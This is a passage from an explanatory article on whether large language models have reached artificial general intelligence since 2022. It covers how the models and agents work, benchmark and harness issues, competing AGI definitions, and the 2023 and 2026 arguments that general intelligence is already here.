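# Whether large language models have achieved artificial general intelligence since 2022

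## Three claims about large language models since 2022

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text to read, write and converse in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and according to the History.com entry *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), it soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history. Since then, people have said that language models have brought, or are about to bring, three things: artificial general intelligence, armies that fight without human direction, and job loss across the whole economy. Settling one of these claims does little to settle the other two, although believers and sceptics alike often treat them as a single prediction about how powerful AI will become.

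### From text predictor to agent

An LLM is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that whenever such a network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better. A language model trains by repeatedly predicting the next word of passages from an enormous collection of text. Nobody programs the rules of grammar into it. To write, the trained network predicts a word, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. Most leading models share a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the earlier words that matter most for each prediction.

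Correctly predicting the next word in "On a high mountain, water boils at a lower…" takes some physics as well as some English. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the science journalist Musser says that prediction in general requires considerable knowledge of the world, which helps to explain why one network can translate, summarise and write computer code.

A bare text predictor does not make a good assistant, since it may continue a question with more questions. OpenAI (2022) described in its launch post how it turned a predictor into ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers. Over several rounds, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to give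 answers with higher scores. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards what trainers prefer. They preferred long answers, so ChatGPT was wordy. It also produced plausible nonsense, which OpenAI acknowledged at the time and attributed partly to the lack of a "source of truth" to check answers against during this stage of training.

Reasoning models, which came next, write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and so use more computing power on each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as one of the main sources of improvement during 2025, with the clearest gains in mathematics, coding and science. Answers in those fields are often easy to check, which probably helps explain the gains.

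An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, with little or no human input between steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next command. In 2025 agents worked far better for programming than for anything else. The computer scientist Newport writes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that the head of the software company Salesforce promised a "digital labor revolution" early that year, but that no equivalent of the coding agents appeared for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent struggled for fourteen minutes without success. Models have changed a great deal since the end of 2025.

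In outline:

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free "research preview".
- During 2025: reasoning models improve quickly in mathematics, science and code, and programmers take up coding agents.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and says that artificial general intelligence may have arrived or be imminent.
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with the AI company Anthropic, releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) recounts that Alpöge developed it with Anthropic's Claude in about six weeks, and that the maintainers of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, certified it the next day.
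- November 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google releases Gemini 4 Neon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, announced on the 18th.

Those last three are the strongest models on public offer in December 2026.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and jagged ability

"Strongest" here means strongest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other or with people. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model first with 65 points, compared with a median of 40 for comparable models. GPT-6.2 Astra is second, and Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index in October, weighting office-type knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge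 equally. In one coding test, the grade depends on whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the agent's change.

A weighted average like this ranks models but does not show where an ordinary person or an expert would fall on the same scale. The scale also changes, because benchmarks become less useful over time. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because models' scores were so close to the ceiling that the test no longer distinguished between them. Public questions can also leak into training data, so 60% of the current index comes from tests with private questions or answers. Even a well-maintained benchmark may give too favorable a picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

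Arithmetic explains some of that gap. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The higher figure is the relevant one for a mathematician who needs one valid proof and can discard the failures, while the lower figure is more relevant to an employer who wants invoices paid correctly every day.

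Agents are also hard to compare because the same model can score very differently in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Some engineers call it a "scaffold", and confusion between the two words prompted Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Anthropic treats them as synonyms, and points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) scores Neon at 59 as a coding agent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 58, but Neon ran in Google's Antigravity and Fable in Anthropic's Claude Code, so it is hard to tell how much of either score is due to the model alone.

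Averages also hide how uneven the models are. A model can be far above people at some tasks and far below them at others that people find easier, which people in the field call jagged ability. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, comes first on a test of scientific research tasks and second on factual knowledge in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but its coding score is no better than its predecessor's. Its "hallucination rate", which measures how readily a model guesses when it does not know the answer, is 59%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues found something similar on their own 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), where Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately left out government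 and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the frontier, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much of the economy's work a model can do.

### What the three claims say

Each claim needs a working definition, if only so that people who disagree are disagreeing about the same thing.

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks.
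- An autonomous military force is a set of units that carry out whole missions, including attacks, without human direction.
- Economy-wide job loss is a lasting fall in total employment, or a lasting rise in unemployment, that can be traced to AI.

All three leave room for dispute, especially the first, which does not specify which people or which tasks. They are still precise enough to show that one claim can be true while another is false.

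Employment could stay level for years after a system passes an agreed test of general intelligence. Firms might be slow to adopt the system, find it too expensive, or use it to produce more with the staff they have. Something similar but milder had already happened by the end of 2025. Leading systems could pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence.

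A drone that picks its own target needs a camera, a flight controller and a small neural network trained on pictures to tell a tank from a tractor. It does not need a language model, or anything else that could hold a conversation or draft a letter. Such a drone would count as an autonomous weapon because it selects and attacks a target without further human intervention, but it would not amount to an autonomous military force or provide any evidence about AGI.

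Three questions help distinguish the claims. One is where the threshold lies. Musser notes that generality and level of intelligence are separate scales. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the earliest language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who requires only generality will date the arrival of AGI years earlier than someone who also requires expert skill, even if they agree on the facts. Similarly, the claim about armies depends heavily on whether one self-guiding weapon is enough, and the claim about employment depends on how large a fall counts and how long it must last.

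The meaning of a figure also depends on what was measured and how. A count of announced layoffs, for example, differs from total employment, which also reflects hiring. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, widened from 3 points to 12. The new choice of tests may explain part of that change.

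Another question is whether language models caused these developments. Unemployment rises in recessions, with or without AI. A weapon that steers itself may not rely on language models at all. When a mathematician, a language model and a proof-checking program produce a proof together, it takes some work to determine how much of the result reflects the model's ability.

### One forecast or several: the Sacks post

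David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, combined two of the three claims, leaving out the one about armies, in a post on X on 9 August 2025. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it in full. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote. By his account, doomers expected one leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly reach superintelligence, which means an AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Instead, he saw companies overtaking one another with models of similar strength and different specialities. He added that models could not set their own goals, and needed people to supply context and check the output. He concluded that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself".

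The argument skips steps. If no single company has pulled far ahead, that is evidence against one account of how superintelligence would arrive. But several companies might still reach general ability at about the same time, which would also produce a cluster of similar models. The point about jobs rests on a separate assumption, that people must start and check the work, which could stop being true. Sacks partly allowed for this. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

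The economics blog Marginal Revolution agreed with him, describing GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, as pleasing but no support for the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, was less sure about jobs. He cited a survey by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which layoffs jumped 140% in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". That category is broad enough to include much besides language models. He also mentioned the shrinking wage advantage of college graduates, but acknowledged that a weakening economy might explain it as well as AI.

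Models have stayed clustered in the sixteen months since, much as Sacks described. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index at the end of October 2026 with 58 points. Within weeks, newer models from three different companies had passed it, and the top three were within four points of each other. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the same long-standing conjecture in the theory of computation. Close rivalry has thus coincided with very rapid progress, a combination the post did not lead readers to expect. The division of labour has shifted, but according to VentureBeat's survey of the November results, human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies.

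Sacks has not changed his view on jobs. In June 2026, after leaving his White House role, he told Fox Business that the economy was showing "the exact opposite" of a job apocalypse. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him on the 172,000 jobs added in May, many of which he credited to AI. One month of job gains or layoffs cannot show whether AI is creating or destroying jobs. Sacks's view of AI's dangers had changed somewhat. In the 2025 post he had declared that "Oppenheimer has left the building", but he now described Anthropic's model Mythos as being at the level of a cyber weapon.

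In September 2026 three heads of leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, argued that their sudden unity was suspicious and that the hacking incident behind the alarm pointed to a badly trained model rather than one that was too clever. Sacks remained unconvinced and said "I think this is becoming a panic" that month in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

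## How artificial general intelligence is defined

Researchers have used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for almost thirty years without agreeing on what it means. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test that could settle the matter. Many definitions and tests exist, and the same system could meet some and fail others.

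### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article about military technologies. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object to the comparison with the brain because language models have succeeded without learning as people do, which suggests that a machine need not resemble a brain to perform the same tasks.

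Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the book's definition, which requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. Legg gave a shorter description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. It doesn't specify which tasks or which people, and much of the later work on definitions tries to do so.

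Two older ideas are related to AGI but distinct from it. Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950 tests whether a judge can tell a machine's text from a person's, though in practice the result often shows how easily people are fooled. John Searle's "strong AI" of 1980 is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. There is no accepted method for detecting a mind in a machine, so Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition. Like most current definitions, theirs is based on what a system can do.

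### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg's first attempt at a precise definition also made no reference to people. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which he wrote with Marcus Hutter, proposed a single number for the intelligence of any agent. An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, a broader sense than the one now common for language models. Legg and Hutter started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

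One of their examples is a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always 1, which wins half the time. With biased coins another guess may be better, and an intelligent player will notice this after a while and switch. To get from one game to intelligence in general, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's results over every possible game:

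Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, in effect a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has observed, done and earned so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as the coin game. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
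- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a very short program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
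- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure. It excels only at chess, a fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and gets almost no reward in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have produced reward, because that program gets some reward in almost every environment.

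The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although there is a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter want the measure to favour agents that expect 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the grounds for the formula. The objection matters because the weights make a large part of any agent's score depend on worlds with very short descriptions, and those worlds may not resemble an office or a hospital.

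Nobody can calculate Υ for any agent. Finding K requires finding the shortest program that produces a given description, which means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop. Υ also covers infinitely many environments, and a real test can sample only a few. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call Υ "only asymptotically computable" and look for a workable substitute.

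Legg and Hutter replied that a definition is different from a test. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. Similarly, a developer can train a model for the questions in an AI benchmark. But while their formula can in principle rank two agents, it also sets no score for reaching AGI, and better approximations would not fix this. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would fall on the scale, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well.

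### Google DeepMind's levels

In 2023, Legg, Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI on two separate scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge a system's English writing only against that of adults fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance, and it is rated as either narrow or general. A general system must reach that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and deciding when to ask for help.

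| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
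| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The levels make rival definitions easier to compare. Morris and colleagues place Legg's early description at about Competent. OpenAI's definition corresponds to Virtuoso, and the argument that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because of their breadth corresponds to Emerging.

No human being is "Competent" in this sense. A good accountant may be better than half of all accountants and still be unable to read Finnish, set out a legal defence or write software, while a Competent AGI would have to match the median practitioner in most such fields at once.

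Morris and colleagues did not build a test for their levels. They expected that a system would need to perform a very high share of the tasks, probably short of 100%, but did not specify the share or list the tasks. They also wanted the list to keep growing, since nobody can write down everything a general intelligence might do. It is therefore easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has, because failing one ordinary task that people can do is good evidence against it, while a long run of successes does not rule out failing a later test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the choice of benchmarks and any certification remain tied to Google DeepMind, which also builds the models.

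Another complaint is that generality has only two values, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use five grades instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these depend on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. Five grades suit language models better because their abilities are so uneven. For example, a model that does half of all office tasks very well and the rest badly is neither narrow nor general in any useful sense.

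In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team again including Legg and Morris, outlined a test. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. A tester would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and a large sample of people, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. A system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks that most people manage. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

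The sample has changed since 2023, though, from adults skilled at the task to a representative group of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. This is a much easier standard for tasks that take training. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their proposal with three hypothetical systems but do not score a real one, and they find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

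### OpenAI's charter: economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Unlike Legg's description, this requires the system to be better than people and to work largely on its own. A model that proves a theorem after a mathematician has chosen the problem and suggested the strategy may be very capable, but it is doubtful that it counts as highly autonomous. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, because people may decide to limit how independently a highly capable system works.

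A definition based on work is attractive because economists already measure work, but it leaves some questions open. "Most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most of the wage bill, and each would give a different date for the arrival of AGI. The charter does not specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. If cooking, nursing and building do count, a language model without a body could not qualify. The value of work also changes over time. Calculating by hand was a paid occupation until machines took it over, and it is no longer considered valuable work, so a definition that counts only what people still pay for may exclude tasks that machines have mastered.

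Morris and colleagues raise two further problems. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. Also, a system produces economic value only when someone uses it, which may depend on law, custom or cost. They would call a system AGI once it can do the work, whether or not any firm uses it. On a strict reading of the charter, the system might not count as AGI until a firm does.

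Other proposals define AGI by how much money an AI can make. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Profit is a poor proxy for generality. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

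### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least matches the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. The 33 researchers include both prominent believers in rapid progress and the sceptic Gary Marcus. They adapted their list of ten broad abilities for AI from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

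| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
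| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what recent experience has taught | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgment | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. (An early version of the paper gave 58%.) GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with gains in seven of the abilities and none in storage, retrieval or speed. Both models scored zero on storage, which is tested with questions about things like the topic of yesterday's conversation or the ending of a novel draft the user shared the day before.

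A later model with full marks in the other nine areas but no lasting memory would score 9 × 10 + 0 = 90%, which sounds close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case themselves, saying that such a system would have a kind of "amnesia", and advise publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores.

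They allow that other weightings could be reasonable, but the choice of average matters at least as much. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores, as fractions of full marks, and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. The forgetful model and GPT-5 would both score 0%. If the forgetful model then earned one of the ten points for storage, its geometric mean would rise to 79%, because the tenth root of 0.1 is about 0.79. The profile of ten scores is more informative than either average, because the ordinary average hides a missing ability and the geometric mean exaggerates a small gain from zero.

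The points within each ability are also open to question. Planning, tested with puzzles such as fitting a trip to three cities around flights and a meeting, is worth one point. Moving a computer mouse quickly, tested with tasks such as drawing as many circles as possible in twenty seconds, is also worth one point. The two seem unlikely to matter equally to whether a machine is generally intelligent, although a theory derived from tests of people treats both as parts of the human profile.

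People grade models by applying the task specifications, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach somewhat different scores. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The well-known 57% is the score for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025 and has since replaced several times.

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" to mean the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for this pattern in language models. Among 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% among people. In this sense, language models already had general intelligence. But the correlation does not show how capable the models are, since a group of weak models would show the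 same pattern if the same ones did best on every test. Newer models also tend to beat older ones on all tests, which raises the figure. On four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure is based on only four models.

### ARC Prize: learning as efficiently as people

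François Chollet, who devised the ARC family of reasoning puzzles, considers all such scores irrelevant. In Krakauer's summary, Chollet argues that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, therefore defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, and just as efficiently.

Two programs might play a new card game equally well, one after twenty hands and the other after twenty million, but only the first learned about as quickly as a person would. Under this definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, a system with no professional knowledge could be AGI if it learned quickly enough, while one with vast knowledge could fail to qualify.

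The foundation's current test, ARC-AGI-3, places an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, so it must work out both the goal and how to reach it. The test loosely resembles Legg and Hutter's measure, which sums performance over all computable environments, but it uses a small set of games and takes human performance as the standard.

Efficiency is hard to measure because one has to decide what counts as experience. A language model that masters a game in ten moves has usually been trained on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. Human players also bring prior experience, from years of handling objects and playing other games. Counting only the moves made during the test leaves out this earlier experience, and works best if the game is new to both the model and the person. No finite set of games can establish that a system is able to learn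 "any" skill, so a bad result is stronger evidence against AGI in this sense than a good result is for it.

### Metaculus: criteria for a forecast

Forecasters need a definition of AGI that anyone can apply on a given date. The harder of two long-running AGI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, is Barnett's (2020) *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It requires a single unified software system that can do everything on a list of tasks, each of which at least some people can do. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and audio, and in which judges actively try to expose it as a machine, according to a copy of the question with the same title on Manifold, a prediction market. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, do well on exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve programming problems like those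 used in job interviews.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) drops the robotics requirement. The system must pass an easier Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences using common sense, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play.

Neither question had resolved by October 2025, when the typical forecast was August 2027 for the weaker question and October 2033 for the harder one. Part of the six-year gap between the two lists of criteria presumably reflects robotics, and progress in language models is weak evidence of progress in robotics. The criteria were sensible guesses in 2020 about what would be difficult for a machine, but some of the exam questions have since become easy, and neither list requires a system to do a job for a month.

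### The choices on which they differ

A machine's rating depends heavily on which people it is compared with. The least skilled professional translator of Finnish would rank near the top of a representative sample of adults from almost any country except Finland, because hardly anyone elsewhere speaks the language. The same person would rank last among skilled translators. A language model that translated Finnish equally well would therefore score very high against the human baseline of Burnell and colleagues but fall short of Competent on the 2023 levels.

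The definitions differ just as much in the tasks they cover. Hendrycks and colleagues test basic abilities and leave out specialised professional skills, so they warn that their score does not directly predict automation. The definition in OpenAI's charter is almost entirely about automating work. A model could have all ten abilities on the Hendrycks list and still lack the training to audit a bank, or it could do most paid office work and be unable to follow a musical rhythm. Both Morris and Hendrycks, with their respective colleagues, exclude physical work, while the harder Metaculus question requires it and the charter is unclear about it.

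Definitions of AGI also differ on whether a system must be able to learn or only to perform well now. The charter mentions only performance. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills as one condition among several, Hendrycks and colleagues give lasting memory a tenth of the total score, and ARC Prize defines AGI entirely by learning. This difference is unusually important for language models. A person who performs well has nearly always learned well, so employers and schools can treat performance as a sign of the ability to learn. A model may perform very well because of training that ended months ago, yet retain nothing from the job it is doing today.

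Finally, testers must decide whether the software around a model counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole product, including its harness and built-in tools, because that is what people use. They concede that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator, and they suggest giving human participants the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a model that looks facts up because it cannot recall them reliably, or rereads an enormous transcript because it cannot form memories, is working around a defect in a way that creates an illusion of generality. The choice of software can change a score greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, while according to AGI Society it scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one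 step to the next.

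## The case that general intelligence is already here

If breadth alone is enough, artificial general intelligence arrived with the first popular chatbots. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig took this position in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They acknowledged that the best models at the time still got simple sums wrong and invented court cases. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which makes such models, and Norvig used to direct Google's research.

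### Breadth before skill

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude as they now look back on ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and short of memory by later standards, but it could follow sequences, loops and conditional instructions, which made it the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later machines were far better computers without being more general.

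"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" lists five kinds of generality in language models. The models cover any topic that people have written about online, perform many kinds of task, handle images and sound as well as text, work in dozens of languages, and take instruction. The ability to take instruction matters most to the argument. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections, recommended treatment and did nothing else. Later systems handled several tasks, but only those their engineers had foreseen. A language model can pick up a new task from a description, or from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. In one of the essay's examples, a model is asked for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". A model can therefore attempt any task that a person can describe, without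 anyone having to build a system for it.

The claim is more limited than the title suggests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that the models are competent at nearly any information task that people can do, as long as it can be put into language and its results can be measured. This excludes physical work such as plumbing, and much office work that nobody knows how to score. "Competent" is also generous, since GPT-4 scored 27 points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. But their claim is about breadth, and they treat removing every flaw as a task for superintelligence. They also say that the models of the time were not qualified to be lawyers or doctors, even though the models could pass the exams, so they agree about the facts with readers who take AGI to mean a machine that can replace a professional.

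Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why so few people accepted that AGI had arrived: justified doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that human beings are special, and worry about the economic consequences. They also distinguish empirical from prescriptive criticism. Empirical critics say that a certain method will not work, and a good enough test result proves them wrong. Prescriptive critics say that a system must not only pass the test but also be built the right way, for instance with explicit symbols and rules of logic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism. They think that passing a good test should be sufficient, and that people should amend the test if it isn't.

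The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom the essay names as one of the critics attached to symbolic AI, replied within about a week. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), he placed the essay in a long line of premature announcements going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently thought computer vision would take a summer.

### The argument in Nature

By February 2026 the models were much stronger, and Nature published a more demanding version of the case as an invited comment. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answered yes. Two of the four authors are philosophers, one is a computer scientist and one is a linguist. The following rough outline of their argument is based on passages in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, and on Johnson's account for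 the University of California.

1. People have general intelligence. A pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates. No sharp line separates the two, but clear cases are enough to work with.
2. General intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. It also requires depth, meaning strong performance within those areas.
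3. It does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. Nor does it require a humanlike mind or abilities beyond those of people.
4. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer intelligence "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and no single test is decisive.
5. The same standard should apply to machines. To ask more of them is a bias in favour of humans.
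6. The evidence comes in three tiers. The Turing-test tier takes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier takes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier takes revolutionary scientific discoveries.
7. Leading models meet the first two tiers. Very few people reach the third, so it cannot be a requirement. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

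The third step removes most of the popular objections to the claim that general intelligence is here. Chen and colleagues think industry has confused the question by demanding perfect reliability, instant learning or great discoveries, which are conditions for profit or superintelligence. An employer may reasonably want all three, but would not call a job applicant unintelligent for lacking them.

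Since February, models have also helped prove famous conjectures, which might count towards the third tier. The argument does not depend on these proofs. Its fifth step matters much more, and most replies from philosophers attack that step in some way.

### What the Turing test measured

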